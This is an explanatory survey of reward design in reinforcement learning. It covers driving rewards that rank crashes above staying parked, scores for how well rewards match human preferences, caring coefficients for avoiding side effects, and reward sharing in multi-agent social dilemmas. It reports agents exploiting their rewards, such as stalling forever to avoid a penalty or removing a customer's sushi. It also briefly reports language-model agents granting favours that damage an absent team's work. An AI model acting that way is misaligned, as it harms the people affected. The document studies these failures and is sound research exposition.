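Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it drive to a certain crash, but seven of the nine rewards rank the crash higher. One of them comes from a 2019 paper by Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka on driving through a roundabout. A car driving at 5 metres per second earns 4.9 every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, so about two tenths of a second of driving offsets the collision penalty. For a 125-metre route, Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 1,225 for a successful drive, 601.5 for a crash halfway and −50 for staying parked.

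These seven rewards have a more basic fault than the courier's, since they get the ranking itself wrong. The other two rank all three drives correctly, so they are the ones that show whether a correct ranking is enough. In one of them, which Isele and colleagues used in 2018 for crossing road junctions, a collision costs 10, reaching the far side earns 1 and each time step costs 0.01. The estimated returns are 0.8 for success, −1 for staying parked until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. The indifference point is

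p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

So under this reward, trying to cross is better than staying put if the car crashes in fewer than about one in six attempts.

To compare the rewards with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into a distance per collision. At the junction reward's indifference point, a car makes about five successful 20-metre crossings for every crash, or has one collision every 0.11 kilometres. They then estimated how far American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel per police-reported collision, and multiplied the collision risk by 37 to account for drunkenness. Even the strictest of the nine rewards has an indifference point with about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the estimate for drunk drivers of that age.

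The comparison is rough because the returns depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, police reports miss minor collisions, and junctions are more dangerous per metre than the average road. One of the nine tasks was a racing game, for which real-world safety standards make little sense. But a factor of 2,000 leaves a lot of room for error. The bigger limitation is that these were research projects from 2017 to 2020, so the results can't be applied to the driverless taxis now on the road.

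Part of the explanation may be how researchers chose the rewards. All eight teams that described their process used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the trained agent drove satisfactorily. Rewards with very different indifference points can produce agents that look satisfactory in a limited number of test drives.

Of the 19 papers, 13 also rewarded ways of driving well rather than the results of driving well. Some penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Even a reward for results can fail to match what people want. If the reward is proportional to progress along the route, a service that always stops halfway has the same expected reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would certainly prefer the second for their own commutes.

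One objection to these tests is that a realistic penalty for crashing might prevent a car from learning to drive. The car crashes often early in training, so with a large enough penalty it would correctly learn that its current driving is worse than not moving, and might then stay parked and never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that designers may be able to avoid this by starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well. They also argue that a lenient penalty doesn't solve the problem for long, because the penalty that discourages crashes without discouraging driving depends on how well the car currently drives, and would generally have to rise as the car improved.

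They therefore propose keeping the true reward fixed, with a tolerance for risk that would be acceptable on real roads, and changing only a temporary training reward. The training penalty for crashing would start low and rise gradually to its true value, so the car would end up optimising the true reward. This is reasonable in principle, but they didn't test it, and they leave it to future research to show that such rewards can be learned in practice.

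### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

Each driving test checks a single comparison. More recently, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposed a score for how well a reward agrees with people's preferences overall, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of runs, or pairs of gambles over runs, and the reward ranks the same pairs by expected return. If there are no ties, the score is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. It ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

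Their example is another car, with a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This reward ranks the three certain outcomes correctly, so it scores 1 on them. They then add a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would probably rather stay parked. The reward now ranks five of the six pairs of options correctly and one incorrectly, for a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. To rank the sixth pair correctly, the return for a crash would have to be below −90.

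In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners repeatedly chose between two rewards for an agent that has to find food and water on a small grid. They picked the reward that led to better performance 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the score.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Another 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the landing pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% if not. The groups had only six and five people, so the true size of the difference is very uncertain.

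Both studies used rankings of single runs and included no gambles. Such rankings can still narrow down the weights if the runs differ in enough ways. For instance, if the courier could make several extra deliveries, the hospital could say whether two of them were worth more than the robot's own parcel. But a reward can match every ranking of single runs and still lead the robot to take far too much risk, as the example with the crash at −50 shows.

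The same limitation applies when a program learns the reward from rankings. Muslimani and colleagues used a smooth version of the score as a training objective. They prove that if the rankings contain no errors, then in the limit where the smooth version becomes exact, a reward is optimal if and only if it agrees with every ranking. Rankings of the courier's four end states would therefore give a program no basis for choosing s = 5 over s = 6.

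The score also needs a fair amount of data. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the score could predict which rewards would produce the racing agents that a judge preferred after training. The judge was an AI model that evaluates images and text. The predictions were comfortably better than chance only when the score used about 100 or more of the judge's preferences.

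### When preferences can be written as a reward

Even if the hospital stated its preferences over gambles as well as over end states, there might not be a reward that matched them. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms guarantee a number for each complete run, but a reinforcement learning agent usually receives a Markov reward, which is given at each step and depends only on what has just happened.

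Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward requires one more axiom. Suppose the hospital prefers one run to another, and the same step, such as a minute's wait for a lift, is added before both. Under the axiom, adding the step multiplies the difference in value between the runs by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor, called the step's discount, depends only on the step. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward with such discounts represents them.

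The reward is then unique except for its unit, so once the hospital has stated all its preferences over gambles, the designer can double every reward but can't change the ratios between them. The designer can choose between s = 5 and s = 6 only because they started from a ranking of end states, which is a small part of those preferences.

Some preferences that seem reasonable violate the axioms. If the robot's own parcel contains blood for an emergency, the hospital might prefer any chance of delivering it, however small, to guaranteed delivery of the other parcel. The hospital then has no indifference point, so its preference violates continuity. No positive s can represent this preference, and s = 0 would make the robot indifferent to whether the other parcel arrived. Bowling and colleagues also show that an objective with a constraint, such as maximising one expected reward while keeping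 another above a limit, can violate both continuity and independence.

An earlier paper, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), specifies tasks by behaviour instead of outcomes, in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of runs. For each, it proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples, adapted to a courier robot, shows why. Suppose the robot goes down two corridors, and the hospital doesn't mind which side it keeps to, as long as it uses the same side in both. Then "left, left" and "right, right" should be optimal, but "left, right" should not. But if the first two are both optimal, left and right must be equally good in each corridor, so "left, right" is optimal too. The problem disappears if the robot's state records which side it used in the first corridor,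 because the reward in the second can then depend on it.

Such cases are common in small examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for environments with a handful of states, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the sets. They also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested it on the four-by-three grid from Russell and Norvig's textbook, with a 35% chance of slipping and two very cautious policies as the acceptable set. The method produced a reward from which a learning agent quickly found one of the two policies. The usual rewards of +1 and −1 led to slightly different behaviour.

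The method requires an exact description of the environment, and the reward it finds may not work in any other. Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. Bowling and colleagues use preferences about what happens and how likely it is. These preferences don't depend on the environment, so a reward that represents them is valid in any environment.

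This difference matters when the renovation of the old wing makes a robot with s = 5 switch from plan A to plan B. If the designer chose 5 because the hospital is indifferent between a 50% chance that the robot's own parcel is delivered and certainty that the other one is, and the hospital's other preferences also fit the weighted sum, then the hospital now prefers plan B. But if the designer chose 5 because it made the robot take plan A in the old building, the number never represented the hospital's view of the risk, and the switch may be a mistake.

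## What happens as one agent gives more weight to others?

The hospital courier and its plans are invented, but Alamdari and colleagues trained simulated agents and varied the weight on others while keeping everything else the same. Their caring coefficients work like the weights a and b. The experiments show at which weights an agent changes its behaviour and what is lost with each change.

### A reward for the state the agent leaves behind

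In their basic set-up, the learning agent first acts alone. When its run ends, other agents use the same environment in whatever condition it is then in. The learning agent receives its own reward at every step, plus an extra reward at the last step for what the others can expect afterwards:

Ordinary step: α₁·r₁

Last step: α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the state where the run ends, and α₁ and α₂ are the caring coefficients. F(s′) is an estimate of the others' future return, based on value functions. A value function V gives the return someone can expect when starting from each state. The agent's guesses about the others are a list of these functions, each with a probability P(V).

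Alamdari and colleagues compare three versions of F in a small world with six agents. Each agent enters through its own door, plays with a doll, leaves it somewhere and exits through the same door. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1. The learning agent goes first, with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10.

| Version | F(s′) | Where the agent leaves the doll |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V)·V(s′) | Close to most of the agents |
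| Worst case | The lowest V(s′) that has a positive probability | Where the furthest agent has the shortest walk |
| Harm only | Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀)) | Where it was, because moving it would harm one of the others |

In the third version, s₀ is the starting state, and taking the minimum removes any reward for improving on that state. The agent may still do some harm if it then does just enough good to offset that harm. With no extra reward, the agent leaves with the doll.

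So a weight of 10 leads to three different outcomes, depending on how the designer measures the others' welfare. The following experiments use the expected return, or its step-by-step equivalent, and vary the weight.

### Two agents and one key

Craft World is a grid loosely based on the game Minecraft. Two agents each want to make a box and then leave. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and the key to the factory. There is only one key, and agents can put it down in only two places.

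In one experiment, both agents start in the same corner and act at the same time, so the learning agent receives the other agent's reward as it arises, multiplied by α₂, instead of an estimate at the end. The other agent follows a fixed routine. It collects the key, the hammer and the wood, makes its box, puts the key back near the exit and leaves. If the key is missing, it waits where the key should be. Each agent loses 1 for every step, and the other agent loses a further 100 if it never gets the key.

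Alamdari and colleagues set α₁ to 1 and found three kinds of behaviour:

| α₂ | What the learning agent does | Its return | Other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The switches follow from the returns. The learning agent maximises its own return plus α₂ times the other agent's, so it is indifferent between keeping the key and returning it when

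−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂

which gives 90α₂ = 1, or α₂ = 1/90. It is indifferent between going first and going second when

−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂

which gives 8α₂ = 8, or α₂ = 1.

The learning agent loses 1 by returning the key, and the other agent gains 90. Waiting shifts a loss of 8 from the other agent to the learning agent, so the total stays at −58. In both cases, the learning agent switches when α₂ equals its own loss divided by the other agent's gain. The courier's threshold is the same ratio, calculated from probabilities instead of steps.

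A similar condition in biology is Hamilton's rule, under which an animal helps a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, exceeds the animal's own cost. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies the rule to two agents that want to swap places and would otherwise block each other. The cost and benefit there have different units, so comparing them is less simple than in Craft World, where both are measured in steps.

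A designer doesn't need to choose the weight precisely in Craft World, because every weight between 1/90 and 1 produces the same sensible behaviour. But the lower limit depends on the penalty of 100. If the other agent lost only 20 for not getting the key, its total reward without the key would be −43, and returning the key would raise that by only 10. The learning agent would then keep the key at any weight below 1/10. A designer who chose a weight of 0.05 would therefore get an agent that returns the key when the penalty is 100 but keeps it when the penalty is 20.

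### More help and a lower total

In another Craft World experiment, the agents act one after the other, and the first has more ways to help the second. It can carry extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory, although leaving the wood there lowers its reward by a further 12. Alamdari and colleagues trained the first agent at 700 values of α₂, the weight it gives to the second agent, between 0 and 7. With a small positive weight, it returned the key. With larger weights, it left the key close to the second agent's door and carried materials for it.

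As α₂ rose, the first agent's return stayed the same or fell, and the second agent's stayed the same or rose. This pattern follows from the same argument that showed a larger s never makes the courier more reliable. The sum of the two returns was highest at middling values of α₂ and lower at high values.

These experiments have no discounting, so an agent with α₁ = α₂ = 1 maximises the sum of the two returns, and no other weights can produce a higher sum. With α₂ = 7, the agent will accept a loss of up to 7 to spare the other agent a loss of 1. If the extra wood saved the second agent four steps, the first agent would accept the loss of 12 to get it whenever α₂ was above 3, and their combined return would fall by 8.

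Neither experiment tests whether caring about others makes an agent less likely to finish its own task. The worlds are deterministic, and no agent can leave without making a box, so the only downside of helping is that the learning agent takes more steps. In a world where things break down, extra steps would also make the agent less likely to finish. If each step carried a 1% risk of ending the run, a 25-step run would succeed 78% of the time and a 33-step run 72% of the time.

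In a third example, the weight determines how far the agent will walk to keep a task possible for somebody else. The agent collects a parcel from a locked mail room and must leave the key in one of three places. Five people are equally likely to need it next, but some can't enter every room. Alamdari and colleagues give the agent an extra reward equal to a weight, α₂, times the probability that the next person can reach the key. With a weight of 1, the agent leaves the key in the nearest place, which two of the five can reach. With a weight of 5, it walks further, to a room that four can reach, and with a weight of 25 it walks to the common area, which all five can reach. Giving the fifth person access raises the probability by 0.2, so the agent will take up to one extra step for this person at a weight of 5 and up to five at a weight of 25.

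### A fence around the garden

Giving one person more weight can also harm someone else. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, Alice, Bob and the learning agent all want to reach the same exit, and each loses 1 per step. The shortest path crosses Alice's garden, and she loses 20 whenever somebody walks through it. The agent gives Bob's return the same weight as its own.

If the agent gives no weight to Alice's return, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around the garden. With a weight of 10, it also builds a fence, even though this reduces its own reward by 50, and the fence forces Bob to go the long way too.

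Suppose the detour adds four steps. The fence saves Alice 20 by keeping Bob out of the garden, but the agent loses 50 by building it and Bob loses 4 by walking around. Building it is worthwhile for the agent if Alice's weight is above 2.7, because 20 times her weight then exceeds the combined loss of 54. At a weight of 10, the agent counts Alice's 20 as 200, so it builds the fence even though the three together are 34 worse off in unweighted terms.

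A designer could easily produce this result by trying to be careful. A weight of 1 is enough to keep the agent out of the garden. If the designer raised it to 10 as a safety margin, the agent would still stay out, but it would also build the fence. Alice might well approve, but Bob and whoever pays for the fence probably wouldn't, so the case fails the test of informed agreement, or at least needs a rule for weighing Alice's view against theirs.

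### An agent that never finishes

Because the extra reward comes only at the last step, an agent that expects it to be negative can avoid it by never reaching that step. Suppose a kitchen robot has used up an ingredient the next cook needs, so the next cook will lose 30. Serving the meal earns the robot 10 and ends its run. If its other steps give a reward of 0 and both weights are 1, serving the meal gives the robot a return of 10 − 30 = −20, while stirring the pot forever gives it 0. The robot therefore keeps stirring, and neither the diners nor the next cook get anything to eat.

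A small penalty for each step can remove this incentive. If every step of stirring gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, stirring for ever loses more reward than any finite penalty, so the robot serves the meal. Discounting can bring the problem back. With γ = 0.9, stirring for ever gives a total of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, while serving the meal immediately gives 10 − 0.9 × 30 = −17, so the robot prefers to stir.

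Proposition 1, which Alamdari and colleagues prove, gives conditions under which an optimal agent always finishes:

- There is no discounting (γ = 1).
- The agent's own reward is negative at every step.
- Some policy is certain to end the run eventually, whatever state it starts from.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal policy had some chance of going on for ever from some state. In those endless runs, the agent would lose at least a certain minimum at every step, so its losses would grow without limit and its expected return from that state would be minus infinity. But a policy that is certain to finish has a finite expected return, even after the extra reward for the others' losses. The first policy therefore can't be optimal. (The agent must also give its own reward some positive weight, since otherwise its steps are free.)

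The hospital courier doesn't meet these conditions, because it earns 1 for a delivery and 0 at other steps. Its battery ends every run anyway, but a robot that could recharge itself might delay the end of its shift. The designer could discourage this with a small penalty per step but, as in the four-by-three grid, the penalty would also give the robot a reason to take risky shortcuts, so its size matters too.

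Another solution is to spread the extra reward over the whole run. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) do this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the forerunner of this method. Their agent gets extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. This reward is βV at the last step, where V is the average value of those tasks, and (1 − γ)βV at every earlier step. An agent that stays in one state forever receives (1 − γ)βV at each step, which adds up to βV with discounting. It would get the same total by stopping there at once, so it gains nothing by delaying. With γ = 1, the extra reward is zero at every step except the last.

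This reward can create a different perverse incentive. In one test, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer. Once the customer has eaten it, no future task can involve that dish, so the agent takes it off the belt. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's effect with what would have happened if it had done nothing. In their exact calculations, interference fell from once per run to zero. When a neural network estimated the values, it fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per run.

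The harm-only version of the caring reward compares the outcome with the starting state instead. If others will lose something whatever the agent does, the agent still receives less reward, so it has a reason to intervene. Alamdari and colleagues leave other comparisons to future work.

### What the agent has to know about others

Krakovna and colleagues' agent considers what it could do itself in future, which is a poor guide when the next person is different. Alamdari and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, with both caring coefficients at 1. When the next cook had a peanut allergy, an agent that imagined itself as the next cook took one step to clean the kitchen, but the allergic cook still couldn't use it. An agent that used the next cook's value function took two steps to disinfect it. In another test, a tall agent that imagined itself as the next cook put the salt on the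 top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. The agent that used the shorter cook's value function put the salt lower down, which took it no extra steps.

In these kitchen tests, the agent already knows what the next cook needs. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues say in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, a workshop version of the work, that they have not tried to solve the problem of obtaining realistic value functions for other agents. If those value functions are wrong, a large caring coefficient makes matters worse, because the agent will give up more of its own reward to do something nobody wants. Even if they are right, two people's rewards may be on different scales.

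The other agents also follow fixed policies, so they can't adapt to what the learning agent does. The policies were fixed deliberately, on the grounds that a robot can't make people cooperate, but people do adapt. If the second agent in Craft World could learn, it might discover that the first would always wait for it, and take its time with the key. When several agents learn at once, the effect of the weight an agent gives to others depends on how the agents respond to one another.

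In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to build an agent that doesn't need to be told what others value. The agent learns from its own experience what it is like to be in various states, such as trapped in a large vat, and then imagines itself in another's place. It can free a trapped person only by smashing the vat. The agent is rewarded for its own task, reaching a goal quickly, and for improving the other's situation, and it is penalized for damage.

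The results show that two social terms can conflict. In a layout where the occupied vat stood in the agent's way, an agent that cared only about its own task accidentally freed the person 98.7% of the time by smashing the vat. With the penalty for damage, it left the vat alone and freed the person 0.3% of the time. Adding the rescue reward raised the rate to 99.8%. The balance was less clear in a layout where the agent could spare an empty vat by making a detour. There, 52% of the vats survived with both terms, against 56% with the rescue reward alone. These results come from small grid worlds in which the person in the vat never moves.

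Another approach is to protect people's ability to influence what happens, regardless of their goals. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measure this influence by how much a person's actions affect the states that follow. They trained assistants to increase one user's influence, with no weight on a bystander's. The bystander had less influence than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated grid worlds, depending on the conditions. Adding the bystander's influence to the objective would again require choosing a weight for it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that combines the power of many people and penalizes inequality and risk.

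Alamdari and colleagues (2024) present the caring reward as a way to respect different people's values. They suggest giving larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns, or letting a group choose its value function by vote. They report no new experiments, so the effect of either rule on the switch points is still unknown. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the idea to what people know and believe, since an agent can also harm people by leaving them with a false impression. Their extension avoids some of these effects in certain cases.

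Outside grid worlds, *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies language-model agents that grant one another favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also granted a smaller share of favours, down from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of those asking for help fell by the same seven points. An automatic check that reported downstream errors seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours while finding safer ways to do so.

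## What happens when every agent mixes its own reward with the group's?

When every agent in a group is learning, rather than just one while the others follow fixed routines, they can all end up worse off than they need to be, even though each is maximising its own reward. A common remedy is to also give every agent a share of the group's reward.

### A dilemma for two couriers

Suppose two wards each have a courier robot with a few spare minutes. Each robot can either do a small job on its own ward, which earns it 1, or help the other ward, which earns the other robot 3. Each cell below lists robot A's reward first.

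| | B helps | B doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A doesn't help | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns 1 more by not helping, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Not helping is therefore a dominant action for both robots, and the only Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour alone) is the one where neither helps. Each robot then earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had helped.

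This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs that Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) use. They define a social dilemma as a game in which the group's total reward is always higher when an agent cooperates, an agent can do better for itself by not cooperating, and everyone prefers all agents cooperating to none cooperating.

Now let each robot keep a proportion s of its own reward and hand the rest to the other robot:

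A's new reward = s × (A's reward) + (1 − s) × (B's reward)

If A does the small job, it keeps s of the 1 it earns. If it helps, it receives (1 − s) of B's 3. Helping is better when 3(1 − s) is greater than s, so it is the dominant action for any s below 3/4. At s = 0.7, for example, A gets 3 rather than 2.8 by helping if B also helps, and 1.2 rather than 1 if B doesn't.

At s = 3/4, A weights B's reward one third as much as its own. This weight equals A's loss from helping divided by B's gain, the same ratio that determined when the agent in Craft World would return the key.

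### Two measures of how much sharing is enough

Willis and colleagues call the limiting value of s the symmetrical self-interest level. It is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. For the two couriers, it is 3/4.

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) defines an older measure, the selfishness level. A multiple α of the group's total reward is added to each player's own reward, and the selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total becomes a Nash equilibrium. If both couriers help, A gets 3 + 6α. If A stops helping, it gets 4 + 4α. Helping is at least as good once α reaches 1/2, so the selfishness level is 1/2. A's own reward then has a total weight of 1.5 and B's has a weight of 0.5, so B's weight is again one third of A's.

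The measures can disagree because Apt and Schäfer only require the best outcome to be an equilibrium. Suppose two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts hares, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets 0. Hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is zero. But without sharing, a hunter who expects the other to hunt hares does better by hunting hares too. Hunting the stag is the better choice regardless of what the other hunter does only when s is below 2/3. A designer who relied on the selfishness level would add no sharing and might get two agents that hunt hares.

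Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level depends on how much a player can gain by leaving the best outcome, divided by how much the group loses. The largest such ratio is 1/2 for the couriers, but in some games it has no upper limit. Suppose a villager who takes x more wood than is ideal gains x and lowers the village's total reward by x². The ratio is 1/x, which is 10 for a tenth of a unit and 1,000 for a thousandth. No finite α can therefore stop the villager from taking slightly too much, and Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. The harm may still be tiny. With α = 10, this villager would take 0.05 too much, and the village would lose 0.0025.

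The self-interest level also depends on the number of agents. If there are three couriers, and helping gives the other two 1.5 each, the level falls from 3/4 to 3/5. With ten couriers and the same total benefit of 3, it is 1/4. Each courier then keeps a quarter of its reward and gives each of the other nine one twelfth, which is a third of what it keeps. That ratio is the same as before, so the level is lower only because each courier shares with more agents, not because cooperation has become much harder.

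An agent can keep more of its own reward if it shares the rest selectively. Willis and colleagues consider three players in a ring, where each can help only the next one. If each player shares equally with the other two, the most it can keep is again 3/5. But if each gives a quarter of its reward to the player that can help it and nothing to the other, it can keep 3/4. An agent's reward should therefore include the rewards of the agents it affects.

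Cooperation can also increase in steps as s falls. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, give the example of a public fund that multiplies each player's contribution by a high factor up to a threshold and by a lower factor above it, then divides the result equally. A player contributes each part when s is below that part's factor divided by the number of players. With four players and factors of 3 and 1.5, each contributes up to the threshold once s is below 0.75, and everything they have once it is below 0.375.

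### Apples, rivers and mushrooms

A game with thousands of steps has too many possible policies to list in a payoff table, so the 2025 paper estimates the self-interest level by training agents. It uses Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing how several agents behave together.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from patches that regrow more slowly the fewer apples remain, and never regrow once empty. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, which earns the cleaner no reward. Willis and colleagues first trained each agent for its own reward, adding players gradually. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four did well, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches and their total reward collapsed. They then lowered s in steps, so agents that had learned to be selfish had to unlearn it.

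| Share kept (s) | Weight of another agent's reward, if own = 1 | Total reward, Commons Harvest | Total reward, Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1/5 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 3/5 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | 3/4 | – | 4,313 |

The largest s whose total was not statistically worse than the best one puts the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. The first estimate rests on a large jump, from 295 to 540. The second is less secure. A result counted as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for s = 0.29 in Clean Up was 0.06, so the more usual cut-off of 0.05 would have moved the estimate up a step. Each setting also had only five training runs.

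Before reward sharing in Clean Up, three agents cleaned at the start and left for the orchard as soon as apples appeared. With sharing, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, because it received part of the reward for the apples the others picked.

A third world, Externality Mushrooms, was meant to pose a similar problem. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones give a larger reward split among all five agents. Sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total reward. When Willis and colleagues mixed more and less cooperative policies, the total was highest with one uncooperative agent, so the world didn't meet their definition of a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones later gets a share of the reward when others eat the new ones. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore eat green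 mushrooms. Agents trained from the start in the full group didn't discover this and ate almost only red ones.

So agents can behave badly as a group for two reasons. They may be in a bad equilibrium, where each agent is already earning as much reward as it can, given what the others do. Or they may have a learning problem, where an agent could earn more by changing its behaviour but hasn't learned to. Sharing rewards can remove a bad equilibrium by changing what is best for each agent. With the mushrooms, the agents' rewards already favoured the right behaviour, and sharing didn't help them learn it.

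### When full sharing was not the best

If every agent receives an equal share of the total, all of them have the same aim, and the joint behaviour with the highest total is always an equilibrium. In theory, no other weights can lead to a higher total. Willis and colleagues nevertheless got their best results in both apple worlds at the self-interest level, including when they trained new agents that had never met another player. The advantage in the gradual training could have been due to chance. But in Commons Harvest, seven agents with a fully shared reward collected less in total than a single agent did alone, which is a stronger sign that full sharing fell short of the highest possible total. All seven would have received more if one had harvested while the other six stayed away from the apples.

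Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a larger effect. In each experiment, they put agents into teams and gave every agent the same "credo", a set of three weights that add up to 1. One weight multiplies the agent's own reward, one its team's average reward, and one the average reward of the whole system.

They tested 21 credos in a version of the river-cleaning game with six agents in three teams of two, and repeated each test eight times. Agents that cared only about their own reward did worst. But full common interest was far from the best:

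| Own | Team | System | Mean reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 |

Moving a fifth of the weight from the system's reward to the agent's own raised the mean reward by 33%. Radke and colleagues attribute this to the division of labour. In a typical run with all the weight on the system's reward, four agents cleaned the river and only two picked apples. The cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they had little reason to try picking. When agents put 0.2 of the weight on their own reward and the rest on the system's, two cleaned and four picked. With 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on their team's, two of the teams each had one member cleaning the river, and the result was nearly the same. When the team weight fell to 0.6, only one team divided its work properly, and some agents tried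 to rely on others' cleaning.

The best of 21 settings will look good partly by luck, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why four of the five highest results came from neighbouring credos with a large team weight. Rewards also remained almost evenly spread, so the gain did not reduce fairness.

The best credo, written as an exchange rate, is also close to Willis and colleagues' estimate for Clean Up. With six agents, a credo of 0.2 for self and 0.8 for the system gives an agent's own apple a weight of 0.2 + 0.8/6, or 0.33, and another agent's apple a weight of 0.8/6, or 0.13. An agent therefore values another's apple at two fifths of its own. Willis and colleagues estimated between two fifths and a half. The two versions of the game differ, so the match may be accidental, but in both, agents could value their own apples at about twice anyone else's and still cooperate.

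Full common interest did work in Radke and colleagues' second game, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 25 agents in five teams. Agents with a fully shared reward learned to cooperate with everyone. Each agent only had to choose whether to cooperate and did not have to divide up work with others.

Agents in that game that cared only about their team had no reason to help outsiders, but in one setting almost all of them learned to do so. Helping lowered the agent's reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. By Radke and colleagues' calculation, an agent that didn't know its partner's team should cooperate only if the chance of meeting a teammate was at least one in three, and the chance was one in five. These agents could also see which team a partner belonged to, so helping an outsider was a loss to the team. The researchers suggest that the rewards for helping teammates were strong enough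 to make the agents help outsiders too. If so, the agents cooperated because they had learned their own incentives imperfectly, and a better learning method might have made the group worse off.

### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

A learning agent has to work out which of its actions led to a reward. This problem, called credit assignment, becomes harder when the reward depends on what many others did. Radke and colleagues hypothesize that this difficulty explains why full sharing did badly, and Willis and colleagues also suggest this explanation.

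*Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (Radke and Tilbury, 2023) explains how group size affects the rewards each agent receives. If N agents share all rewards equally and one collects a reward r, each receives r/N. As the group grows, some agent collects a reward at nearly every step, so each agent almost always receives a reward, whatever it has just done. The share of an agent's reward that comes from its own action also shrinks.

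Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of picking an apple at each step. An agent on its own gets a reward at 10% of steps, always because it picked an apple. In a group that shares rewards equally, it gets a reward at 47% of steps if there are six agents and 99.5% if there are fifty. In the group of fifty, picking an apple adds only 0.02 to the agent's own reward, while random variation in how many apples the others pick typically moves that reward up or down by about 0.04. The agent can still learn that picking apples is good, but it needs many more steps to be sure.

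An agent can also become "lazy". If it does little while its teammates do well, its reward is still high, so training reinforces doing little. Giving extra weight to the agent's own reward makes its contribution easier to detect, but also brings back some of the selfish incentive that sharing was supposed to remove. The best weight in such an experiment therefore depends partly on the learning method. With a better method, the best credo for the river game might be closer to full sharing.

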